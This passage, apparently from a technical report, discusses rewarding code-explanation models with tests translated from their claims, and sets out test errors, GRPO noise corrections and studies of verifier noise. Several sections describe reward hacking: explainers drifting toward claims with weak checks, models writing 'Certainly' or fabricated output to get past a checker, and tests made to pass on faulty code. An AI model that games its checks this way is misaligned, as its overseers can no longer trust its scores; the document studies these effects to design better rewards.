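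They tested the method with GPT-4.1 mini on 71 Java methods whose developers had later corrected the documentation, and on the 71 corrected versions.

| Rule for reporting a mismatch | Real mismatches reported | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test fails | 41 | 27 | 60% | 59% |
| A failing test passes on the new version | 17 | 3 | 85% | 24% |
| The same, and no passing test fails on the new version | 15 | 2 | 88% | 21% |

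Even the strictest rule's precision fell to 39% when mismatches were rare, with nine accurate descriptions for every inaccurate one. Earlier versions of the tool, mostly using the weaker GPT-4o mini, produced 74 reports on nine open-source projects, and 30 of those reports were correct. Kiecker and colleagues sent the 13 most serious to the developers, and 10 have since been fixed.

The same method could work for explanations. A function written from the `top_k` explanation would probably use a heap, so the search for a heap would pass on the new function and fail on the original. That result would support the verdict that claim 6 is false. A check that fails on both versions should count as undecided. The method can't catch a misreading shared by the test and the new code, and such misreadings caused the two remaining false alarms.

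### Recording the behaviour first

The procedure can also run in reverse. *METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) first used the test generator EvoSuite to run a method and record its results as assertions. GPT-3.5 then compared each recorded result with the documentation and labelled it "correct", "incorrect" or "undecidable".

In one example, a deliberate bug made a method return "ine" as the package name for "line.separator". EvoSuite recorded that result, and the model had to infer from the documentation that it should be "line".

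METAMON queries a model five times about each assertion, then five times about its opposite (for example, that the result is "ine", then that it is not "ine"). A consistent model should reverse its answer. METAMON combines the answers into a score from −1 to 1, counting "undecidable" as 0. Without the reversed questions, negative scores identified wrong results no better than guessing.

Lee and colleagues tested METAMON on 9,482 pairs of assertions and documentation, half with wrong results caused by inserted bugs. When any score of −0.1 or lower counted as a mismatch, precision was 72% and recall was 48%. A stricter threshold of −0.4 raised precision to 93% but lowered recall to 20%. Most pairs scored exactly 0, often because the documentation lacked enough detail to settle the question. Allowing "undecidable" as an answer made the scores a slightly better guide to which results were wrong.

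This order avoids mistakes in writing tests, because the recorded behaviour is real. But a model still has to compare prose with code, and it can get this wrong. For example, GPT-3.5 sometimes accepted that one half is less than one third. METAMON also skips assertions about errors and checks only a method's externally visible behaviour. For `top_k`, it would miss the claims about `ValueError`, the heap and the running time.

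### Training on questions about a program's state

*ExecVerify* shows what execution-based rewards can achieve when no translation is needed. Its questions ask which statement runs next or what value or type a variable has. The reward combines these answers with a prediction of the program's final output:

reward = 2 × ((1 − α) × output + α × share of questions answered correctly)

Here "output" is 1 if the model predicts the final output correctly and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5. A model that gets the output and seven of ten questions right scores 2 × (0.5 + 0.35) = 1.7.

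The researchers generated short Python programs and discarded those whose output a 7-billion-parameter model usually predicted correctly. They first trained that model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning on 30,000 examples, then trained it with the reward on another 30,000. Its average score on tests of reasoning about code rose from 60.8 to 80.8, slightly higher than the 77.9 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. After further training on unit tests, it averaged 57.1 on writing code, compared with 53.9 for the same model trained only on unit tests.

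The model improved most on the kinds of question that earned reward:

| What the reward scored | Predicting which statements run | Predicting variables |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | 51.4% | 67.2% |
| Questions about the next statement | 74.7% | 68.8% |
| Questions about variables | 54.6% | 75.7% |
| Both kinds of question | 73.0% | 74.5% |

The two middle rows and the last row also include the reward for outputs. Similarly, if an explainer's reward covers only returned values, its claims about running time may not improve much.

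### No trained explainer yet

A brief search of preprints on 6 December 2026 found no system that trains a model on tests derived from its own free-form explanations. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software, up to December 2025. In the work they describe, models that explain code in prose are rewarded for similarity to a reference text. They recommend this reward because evaluations also use reference texts, but acknowledge that it captures shared wording better than correct meaning. BLEU, one of these similarity measures, was among the nine methods that had no significant relationship with accuracy in the 2024 trial.

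Several systems have parts of the procedure:

- *ExecCritic* (2026) trains the test writer. The model turns a bug report into a test and earns more reward if correct fixes pass the test and incorrect ones fail it.
- *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* checks explanations but doesn't train on the results. It validated the reasoning in 13 of 20 explanations of memory errors and caught 6 of 8 wrong judgements about whether two programs were equivalent. It tested whether an explanation's claims supported its conclusion, and left checking those claims against the code to future work.
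- Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, repeatedly revise documentation until a model can rebuild the function from it, which also rewards completeness. Tests confirmed the rebuilt code for 53.4% of functions. The method uses prompts and doesn't train the model that writes the documentation.

It is therefore still unknown whether training on such tests makes explanations more accurate.

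### Combining the verdicts

A claim may have several tests, so each claim's test results need to be combined into one result before the claims are combined into a score. Suppose claims 1 to 5 about `top_k` have three tests each, which all pass, while claims 6 and 7 have one test each, which both fail. Counting tests gives 15/17, or 0.88, but counting claims gives 5/7, or 0.71. The first score is higher only because the translator wrote more tests for the true claims. One confirmed failure is enough to fail a claim about all valid inputs.

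There are three simple ways to combine the results into a reward. The reward can be the share of claims that pass, it can be 1 only if every claim passes, or it can give important claims more weight. In the table below, claim 1 has a weight of 3, the claims about the heap and the running time have 2 each, and the other four have 1 each.

| Explanation of `top_k` | Share passed | All-or-nothing | Weighted |
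|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.71 | 0 | 7/11 = 0.64 |
| Running time corrected, heap kept | 0.86 | 0 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| Only mistake is "k smallest" instead of "k largest" | 0.86 | 0 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| Everything correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Scoring an explanation by the share of its claims that pass gives a score that rises with each correction, but it treats every mistake as equally serious. An explanation that wrongly describes the output as the "k smallest" gets the same score as one whose only mistake is to claim the code uses a heap when it doesn't, although the first would mislead a reader about every result. *ExecVerify* uses the share passed to score both its questions and unit tests.

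All-or-nothing scoring matches the labels in the 2024 trial, where a comment was labeled inaccurate if it contained a single false statement. But one faulty check can fail a correct explanation. If each true claim has an independent 5% chance of a false fail, a perfect explanation with seven claims passes 70% of the time, and one with 20 claims passes only 36% of the time, so the explainer would learn to write less. Kiecker and colleagues' simplest rule, which reports a mismatch if any test fails, wrongly flagged 37% of the accurate documentation.

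All-or-nothing rewards also give little guidance early in training. If each explanation has a 5% chance of being entirely correct, about two thirds of groups of eight will contain no correct explanation. Every explanation in those groups gets 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. *The Imitation Game* (2026) describes a softer version, common in training models to reason, that scores each step and uses the lowest score as the reward for the whole answer. This gives partial credit if the steps get graded scores, but if each step can only pass or fail, it is the same as an all-or-nothing reward.

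Weights can reflect how much a mistake in each claim would harm the reader, but someone has to choose them. Setting a fixed weight for each kind of claim before any test runs is safest, because then neither the explainer nor the translator can influence the weights. A faulty check distorts the score more when its claim has a high weight, so the most important claims need the most reliable checks.

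A second reward can depend on the first. Masud and colleagues describe Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code passes its tests. A reward for clear writing could likewise apply only to explanations in which no claim failed, so that good style could not make up for a false claim, such as saying the code uses a heap when it doesn't.

For training, the share of claims passed is a sensible starting point, because it gives partial credit and one faulty check changes it only slightly. All-or-nothing scoring is more useful for deciding whether to publish an explanation, where a person can look at the failed claim before rejecting the text. Either score should be recorded with the counts of "did not run" and "undecided", because a 0.71 from seven completed checks is weaker evidence if ten other checks crashed.

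## How translated tests go wrong, and how often

A check can run without error and still test something other than its claim. This can cause a false fail (a true claim fails) or a false pass (a false claim passes). Most of these translation errors change either the inputs the check tries or what it requires of the result.

| Error in the check | The check becomes | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tries inputs that the claim doesn't cover | Too strict | False fail |
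| Requires more of the result than the claim does | Too strict | False fail |
| Leaves out inputs that the claim covers | Too loose | False pass |
| Requires less of the result than the claim does | Too loose | False pass |

Many translation errors don't produce a wrong verdict, because a test that is too strict still rejects a false claim and one that is too loose still accepts a true claim.

### True claims that fail

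Each of these checks fails, although `top_k` does what the explanation claims:

```python
# Stronger claim: "descending" tested as strictly descending
r = top_k([5, 5, 3], 2)
assert r[0] > r[1]

# Input outside the claim's conditions: k exceeds the length of xs
xs, k = [4, 9], 3
assert len(top_k(xs, k)) == k

# Broken set-up: the items are text, not numbers
xs = "10 9 8".split()
assert top_k(xs, 1) == ["10"]
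```

In the first check, the function returns `[5, 5]`, which is in descending order, but the check fails because 5 is not greater than 5. The second applies claim 1, about the k largest items, to a list with fewer than k items. In the third, Python compares text character by character, so "9" ranks above "10" and `top_k` correctly returns `["9"]`. All three end in an ordinary assertion failure, so giving crashes their own exit code doesn't help.

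A translator can also make a claim stronger by adding to it. In the document-testing trial, the translator turned a warning that a method was no longer supported into the property that calling the method has no effect. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) describes a similar problem with StarCoder, an older model, which wrote more assertions than the test needed. Some of the irrelevant ones failed on correct code.

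### False claims that pass

The four claims quoted in these comments are all false, but every check passes:

```python
# Weaker claim: "strictly descending" tested as descending
r = top_k([5, 5, 3], 2)
assert r[0] >= r[1]

# Vacuous check: "returns the smaller items first"
r = top_k([4, 9, 1, 7], 2)
assert (r == [7, 9], "wrong order")

# Inputs that never reach the case: "never returns a value twice"
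r = top_k([4, 9, 1, 7], 3)
assert len(set(r)) == len(r)

# Expected value copied from the code: "leaves out duplicates"
expected = sorted([5, 5, 3], reverse=True)[:2]
assert top_k([5, 5, 3], 2) == expected
```

The first check is the same as its counterpart among the false fails, except that it uses `>=` instead of `>`. Each check would correctly test the other's claim.

The second check is vacuous because its brackets make Python treat the comparison and the message as a pair of values, and a pair always counts as true. Python prints a warning but runs the check anyway. A check can also be vacuous for only some results. Kaufman and Murali give the example of a model-written condition that checks nothing when the function returns `False`, so it would accept `False` even when that is the wrong result.

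The third check would need a list with a repeated value. Kiecker and colleagues found a false claim that takes an equally specific input to refute. According to its documentation, `startsWithAny`, a method in an Apache text library, ignored the difference between capital and small letters. A test that looks for "hello" at the start of "hello world" would pass, so only a test where the capitalization differs, such as looking for "hello" at the start of "HELLO world!", can refute the claim.

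In the fourth check, the translator computed the expected value with the function's own code, so the result doesn't depend on the claim about duplicates.

### Tests that copy the program

Models often copy a program's behaviour when they can see the code. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) gave models a Java method, its documentation, the rest of its class, a test and an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. The methods came from 24 open-source projects, and the models saw either the original method or a version with a small inserted fault. The fault didn't change what the method was supposed to do, so a correct assertion remained correct.

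| Model | Correct assertions accepted, original code | Correct assertions accepted, faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 65% |

GPT-5 mini, the newest model, was the most accurate on the original code, but its accuracy also fell the most when the code was faulty. Showing it the whole class instead of only the method and its documentation raised its accuracy by 10 percentage points on the original code, but by only 1 on faulty code. Warning GPT-4o mini that the code might contain bugs didn't change the pattern.

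Meaningful names helped the models infer the intended behaviour. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced descriptive test and variable names with names like `test0` and `var1`, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by up to 15 points. A translator that can't see the function's body should therefore at least see the real names of its parameters.

*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) had five models write test oracles from a plain-English requirement, without showing them any code. The oracles matched the requirement more closely than they matched the program. The experiment covered only ten bugs, but it supports writing the check before reading the code.

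Copying can be worse when a model keeps revising its test until the test passes. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) inserted faults into 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some model-written test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then saw the code before the pull request and the faulty code after it, and wrote a test for the changed lines. It had up to six turns to get a test to pass on the faulty code.

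They ran 16,416 of these tests on both the faulty code and the correct code:

| Kind of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Share of tests, by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces the fault | Passes | Fails | 8.4% to 16.9% |
| Reveals the fault | Fails | Passes | 2.4% to 4.8% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 41.4% to 69.5% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% to 37.0% |

In every project, tests that enforced the fault outnumbered tests that revealed it by at least three to one. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with the default settings raised an error. Claude wrote a test that required that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests required an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones.

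When Charoosaei and colleagues carried each fault forward through the project's later pull requests, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed with the fault present at the end. The project's own tests caught only 6% to 36% of those faults along the way.

A translator that starts from a claim should copy the code's behaviour into its checks less often, because the claim gives it a separate description of what the code should do. But if it can revise its checks freely, it may keep changing the check of a false claim until the check passes. It should be able to correct a misspelt name after a crash, but not to change the expected value because the claim failed.

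### Checks that run but test the wrong thing

Newer models make fewer syntax errors, but the faithfulness of their checks doesn't improve as quickly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 C programs submitted to programming contests, 500 of them correct and 903 incorrect. A model saw the contest problem and one program, but wasn't told whether the program was correct. It then wrote a specification in ACSL, a formal language for describing what C code must do, and a tool called Frama-C tried to prove that the program met it.

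If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should fail. Specifications can also fail for other reasons, so the researchers ran up to 40 test cases on each one to see whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. The results for the 903 wrong programs were:

| Model | Valid syntax | Valid and faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.3% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.8% | 24.3% |
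| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 26.0% |

GPT-5.5 led the other two models by at least 23 points on syntax, but by less than 2 points on faithfulness. The real difference in faithfulness may be larger. The automatic procedure couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 valid specifications, often because they were complex, and counted none of them as faithful. In a sample of 50 specifications, human readers judged 15 to be faithful, while the procedure counted only 7. The researchers had also turned off the models' extended reasoning.

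Across the three models, 185 specifications let a wrong program pass. Of these, 111 copied the program's wrong behaviour as if it were required, even though every model had been given the correct requirement. The other 74 were too weak to expose the mistake.

Failures were also hard to interpret. GPT-5.5's valid specifications failed on 95% of the wrong programs, but also on 67% of the correct ones. One correct program used a single formula to count the cells in a diamond shape. The problem defined the shape step by step, so GPT-5.5 wrote a step-by-step specification, and Frama-C couldn't prove that the two were equivalent. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded. Specifications can therefore get a high pass rate by repeating the code.

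Tests avoid this problem because they compare actual results and don't need a proof. For these short programs, careful reading also worked better than formal specifications. When GPT-5.5 reasoned through 557 of the programs in plain English, using a method called HoarePrompt, it accepted 88% of the correct ones and 6% of the wrong ones. Its formal specifications led to only 25% of the correct programs being accepted.

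### Too strict or too loose

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined contracts that had already passed Verus, a proof tool for Rust programs. Each contract consists of a precondition and a postcondition. Five models wrote contracts for 762 functions, and Verus accepted about 7,100 of the 13,716 attempts. Acceptance means that the program meets the contract, but not that the contract describes the intended behaviour.

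In one example, a function returns the shortest list in a collection. Its contract required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so for a collection containing `[1, 2]` and `[3]`, the contract would accept `[9]`.

The researchers applied three further checks to the accepted contracts. They looked for vacuous conditions, tried sample inputs and outputs, and asked Verus to prove that each contract was equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% passed all three. About 24% were provably vacuous or gave a wrong verdict on a sample case. Another 29% failed only the equivalence proof, which may reflect the limits of Verus. Only 1.5% were vacuous, so looking for vacuous conditions alone would miss most of the errors.

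To compare a contract with its reference, let P and Q be the generated precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ those of the reference. Verus tries to prove four implications:

| Implication | What may be wrong if it doesn't hold | Risk for a check |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | The contract leaves out valid inputs | False pass |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | The contract accepts wrong outputs | False pass |
| P ⇒ P₀ | The contract covers inputs it shouldn't | False fail |
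| Q₀ ⇒ Q | The contract rejects acceptable outputs | False fail |

Here, a contract is sound if the first two hold and complete if the last two hold. In 42.5% of the mismatches, the generated contract was sound but not proved complete, so it was at least as strict as the reference. In another 15.9%, it was complete but not proved sound, so it was at least as loose as the reference.

Some of the stricter contracts were better than their references. Wang, Jiang and colleagues reviewed 61 references that looked suspicious and found likely defects in 36. One reference, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, didn't require the result to be in the array, but eleven generated contracts did. After the researchers corrected the reference, ten of the eleven matched it. A mismatch between a check and a trusted answer can therefore come from an error in the trusted answer.

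Executable checks also reject some valid cases and accept some invalid ones, and the balance between these errors depends on the size of the program. *CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to write preconditions and postconditions as Python functions for 2,494 self-contained programming problems and 500 issues in large open-source projects. To pass, a model's conditions had to accept every valid case and reject every invalid one.

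| Tasks and best model | Accepts every valid case | Rejects every invalid case | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single functions, GPT-5 mini | 82.0% | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Large projects, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.4% | 57.2% | 20.2% |

The conditions were more often too loose for single functions, but more often too strict or unable to run for large projects. A third of Claude's failures on large projects came from missing imports or undefined names, and another 19% came from conditions that were too strict. For example, one condition listed the types a result could have but left out ordinary decimal numbers, which a NumPy function legitimately returns.

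Under this strict scoring, one wrong verdict among roughly 200 cases fails the whole task. When cases are counted individually, GPT-5 mini's conditions for single functions accepted 88.5% of valid cases and rejected 95.5% of invalid ones. About half of the failures involved the wrong type or range of input, so when a claim is translated into a test, its conditions matter at least as much as the final comparison.

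A model that can write correct code may still write incorrect checks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet could fix 77% of the issues in the large projects, but wrote fully correct conditions for only about a fifth of them. The models Chen and colleagues tested date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

### What a failing test means

Even a fairly accurate translator produces many misleading failures when most claims are true. Suppose an explainer makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true, and the tests wrongly fail 10% of the true claims and correctly fail 80% of the false ones. That gives 90 misleading failures and 80 correct ones.

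| | Test fails | Test passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 failing tests, only 80, or 47%, mark a false claim. The other 90 are mistakes in the tests. In general, if f is the share of claims that are false, c the share of false claims that the checks catch, and e the share of true claims that they wrongly fail, then:

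share of failures that mark a false claim = f·c / (f·c + (1 − f)·e)

The result depends heavily on how many claims are false to begin with. With c kept at 80%, it changes as follows:

| Share of claims that are false | e = 2% | e = 5% | e = 10% | e = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 46% | 30% | 17% |
| 10% | 82% | 64% | 47% | 31% |
| 30% | 94% | 87% | 77% | 63% |

A false-fail rate of 10% is plausible. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), four models wrote 14,320 unit tests, and about 4% failed because they expected the wrong result. When Konstantinou and colleagues had four models write one assertion for each test of correct code, between 12% and 25% of the assertions compiled but failed, even when the models could see the whole class. Neither study tested translations of single claims, so developers would need to measure the rate for their own translator.

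Reducing false fails helps more than catching more false claims. If the checks in the example caught every false claim, the share of failed checks that correspond to a false claim would rise only from 47% to 53%. Halving the false-fail rate to 5% instead would raise it to 64%. The share also falls as the explainer improves, and would be 14% if only 2% of its claims were false. The same effect lowered the precision of Kiecker and colleagues' strictest rule from 88% to 39% when inaccurate descriptions were rare.

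Anyone who sees a failing test should therefore read the test before concluding that the explanation is wrong. The failure still raises the chance that the claim is false from 10% to 47%. The quickest check is whether the failing input meets the claim's conditions. If it does, the next check is whether the test's comparison matches the claim exactly, for example by using `>=` rather than `>` for "at least".

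In the example, a false claim is eight times as likely as a true one to fail its test. A second failing test would therefore raise the probability that the claim is false from 47% to 88%, if the two tests' errors are independent.

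## What translation errors do to the reward

A person who sees a failing test can read it before blaming the explanation. A training program computes the reward directly from the verdicts, so every false pass and false fail changes the score. Let p be the share of an explainer's claims that are true, a the false-pass rate (the share of false claims that pass), and b the false-fail rate (the share of true claims that fail). True claims contribute p(1 − b) to the pass rate and false claims contribute (1 − p)a, which gives:

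expected pass rate = a + (1 − a − b)p

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 90% were true, and the tests passed 20% of the false claims and failed 10% of the true ones. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.83, which matches the 830 tests that passed.

### Errors that are the same for every claim

Suppose a is 0.15 and b is 0.10 for every claim. An explainer whose claims are 90% true should score 0.825 on average, and one whose claims are 60% true should score 0.60. The formula multiplies the 0.30 difference in accuracy by 1 − a − b, which shrinks it to a 0.225 difference in score. The better explainer still scores higher, as it does whenever a + b is less than 1. If a + b equals 1, true and false claims pass equally often, so the score can't distinguish better explainers from worse ones. If a + b is greater than 1, the worse explainer scores higher.

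The order holds only on average, because a single explanation has few claims. If errors are independent and occur at these rates, the `top_k` explanation with five true and two false claims would outscore a fully correct seven-claim explanation about 4% of the time and tie with it about 13% of the time.

### Errors that differ between kinds of claim

Some kinds of claim are much harder to check than others. Comparing two lists is easy, but a timing test often can't distinguish n log k from n log n. The rates below are invented:

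| Kind of claim | False-pass rate a | False-fail rate b | Share true | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned values | 0.05 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.77 |
| Running time | 0.60 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.775 |
| Stored state | 0.05 | 0.40 | 95% | 0.57 |

Half of the claims about running time are false, yet they pass the tests slightly more often than the claims about returned values, most of which are true. If the reward is the share of claims that pass, the explainer can raise its reward by replacing true claims about returned values with guesses about running time.

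That gain is only 0.005 per claim, but the reward also gives the explainer little incentive to improve its guesses. Correcting a false claim raises its chance of passing from 5% to 95% if the claim is about a returned value, but only from 60% to 95% if it is about running time.

False fails discourage the explainer from making true claims that are hard to test. A check on stored state needs several calls in the right order, and the translator often gets this set-up wrong, so even a claim that is certainly true passes only 60% of the time. Adding a claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to pass than the other claims are on average, so the explainer learns to leave out claims about stored state. Its score rises even though it has dropped its most accurate claims and no longer tells readers what the program stores.

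### How GRPO turns scores into updates

GRPO takes each explanation's score, subtracts the average for its group, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's scores are spread (Rad, Filom and colleagues, *Rate or Fate?*, 2026). The result is called the advantage. Training reinforces an explanation with a positive advantage and discourages one with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

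Translation errors enter through the scores. Subtracting the average cancels any amount added equally to every score, but an error in one explanation's score changes the average and so affects the whole group. Suppose the explainer writes four explanations of `top_k`, each with seven testable claims:

| Explanation | Advantage with correct checks | One random false fail in the correct explanation | Running-time check always passes |
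|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | +1.51 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Running time corrected, heap kept | +0.30 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| As written (two copies) | −0.90 each | −1.00 each | −0.58 each |

The random false fail gives the correct explanation the same reward as one that still describes a heap. In another group the error may affect a different explanation, so over many groups these errors partly cancel. A running-time check that always passes has the same effect in every group. The explanation that corrected the running time ties with the two that didn't, and training discourages all three equally.

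For random errors, Rad and colleagues show that the average gap in advantage between good and bad answers is proportional to 1 − a − b. Their model predicts learning when this number is positive, drift when it is zero, and a growing share of bad answers when it is negative. They found the same pattern when they deliberately corrupted the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. When the number is positive, random errors in their model slow learning but don't change where it ends.

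### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know a and b, they can solve the formula for the share of true claims:

p = (pass rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a pass rate of 0.78, a = 0.15 and b = 0.10, this gives 0.63 / 0.75 = 0.84. If the pass rate comes from 1,000 independent claims, the 95% margin of error is about 0.03, plus any error in a and b.

The correction fixes the average but not the verdicts on individual claims. Of 1,000 claims, 840 are true, of which 756 pass and 84 fail. Of the 160 false claims, 24 pass and 136 fail. The formula recovers the total of 840 true claims, but it doesn't show which 84 of the 220 failed claims are true.

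Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, build the same idea into training. Their models answer mathematics problems, and a checker accepts or rejects each final answer. They assume that the checker accepts wrong answers at a fixed rate a and rejects right ones at a fixed rate b, whatever the question or the wording. They propose two corrections, shown here for a = 0.15 and b = 0.10:

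| | Value if accepted | Value if rejected | Average for a right answer | Average for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward correction | (1 − a)/(1 − a − b) = 1.13 | −a/(1 − a − b) = −0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | b = 0.10 | b − 1 = −0.90 | 0 | −0.75 |

The backward correction recovers the true reward on average, but it requires both error rates and divides by 1 − a − b, which makes the reward erratic when that number is small. The forward correction requires only b. It gives right answers no push on average and pushes wrong ones down, which raises the probability of right answers because the probabilities add up to 1.

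Applying either correction to the scores before GRPO normalises them has no effect. The backward correction multiplies every score by the same number and subtracts the same amount, and normalising undoes both. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the normalised advantages. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives a correction that is exact for a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and approximate for GRPO itself.

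Correcting each kind of claim with its own error rates would still affect an explainer's reward after normalising, because the scores would no longer all change in the same way. The averages in the invented example would return to 0.80, 0.50 and 0.95. But a claim about running time would count as 1.14 if it passed and −1.71 if it failed, so one check that failed by chance could outweigh several that passed.

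Cai and colleagues estimate b during training through appeals, in which a small language model re-examines a random 10% of the rejected answers. If it overturns five rejections, about 50 of the rejected answers were probably right. With 450 accepted answers, b would be 50/(50 + 450), or 10%. The estimate assumes that every accepted answer is right, which is nearly true of a strict mathematics checker but not of tests that a translator writes.

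They trained four small models and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
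| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction with appeals beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals alone, which re-examine some of the rejections, did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models.

Cai and colleagues also tested their corrections, which assume fixed error rates, with rates that varied. They made the checker reject 5% of right answers in ordinary formats and 45% in unusual ones, and accept 20% of wrong answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without a correction lowered its accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The corrections can therefore work when error rates vary somewhat. But every wrong answer was equally likely to pass, so the model could gain nothing by favouring one type of wrong answer over another.

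### How much noise training tolerates

The closest published experiment to a claim-based reward is in Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models to write short Python programs and used the share of three unit tests passed as the reward. They then reversed some of the results at random, in four patterns. With 10% of results reversed, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached these best scores:

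| What the program reversed together | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| Every result in a group | 0.891 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 |
| All of one answer's results | 0.864 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 |

When whole groups were reversed, the average late score stayed within 1 point of the clean run at rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and most comparisons between patterns are based on two runs.

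A translator that writes a new check for every explanation makes separate errors, the kind that did the most harm here. Reusing one check for all the explanations in a group that make the same claim would turn these into shared errors. But Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so their experiment doesn't cover systematic errors, such as a faulty check that stays in use throughout training.

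In practice, a checker's errors seem to be partly shared across answers to the same question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between errors on such answers. Some of this correlation may arise only because hard questions produce more errors.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute that such training is robust. Earlier work had found that models learned almost as well from entirely wrong reference answers, but they found that at least 16% of those "wrong" answers were right. After they removed these, models trained on wrong answers were 8 to 10% less accurate than models trained on right ones. When only 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy still fell by 1.5%. They also corrected 600 database questions, 62% of which had contained human errors. Models trained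 on the uncorrected questions were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not reliably help in either setting, even in the mathematics experiment, where it used the true error rates.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, the findings conflict less than they seem to. Random reversals mostly slow learning, but the wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's mathematics data came from the model's own mistakes. The model already tended to produce those answers, so it easily earned reward for them. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) states that training reinforces a wrong label only if the model can produce the matching answer. An explainer's false claims always meet this condition, because the explainer wrote them.

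Tolerance of wrong labels also depends on the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models withstood up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science but did worse on graph problems at 50%. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so an error rate that is safe in this literature may not be safe for another explainer.

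Systematic errors can do much more damage than their frequency suggests. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with checkers that made predictable errors. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and still improved. An explainer can likewise learn to avoid a kind of claim that often fails.

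False passes were worse. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word, mostly kept its correct arithmetic, and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model wrote code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. A checker that accepted wrong answers only on one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results.

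However, persistent false passes don't always do harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a much larger set. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. About half of the programs they wrongly rewarded were faulty, and the rest failed the larger set for other reasons. Yet the two versions of the model ended only 0.20 points apart on new tasks, and the false passes didn't become more common over 400 training steps.

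That result is less reassuring for explanations. Zhang's model had to solve the tasks it received, but an explainer chooses which claims to make, so it can shift towards the kinds of claim with the weakest checks even if the checks don't change.

### When the explainer changes what it writes

Such a move also defeats the correction for the average. Suppose the explainer starts with mostly claims about returned values and later writes mostly claims about running time, with the same accuracy and error rates as in the invented example:

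| | Start of training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about returned values | 80% | 20% |
| Claims about running time | 20% | 80% |
| Pass rate | 0.771 | 0.774 |
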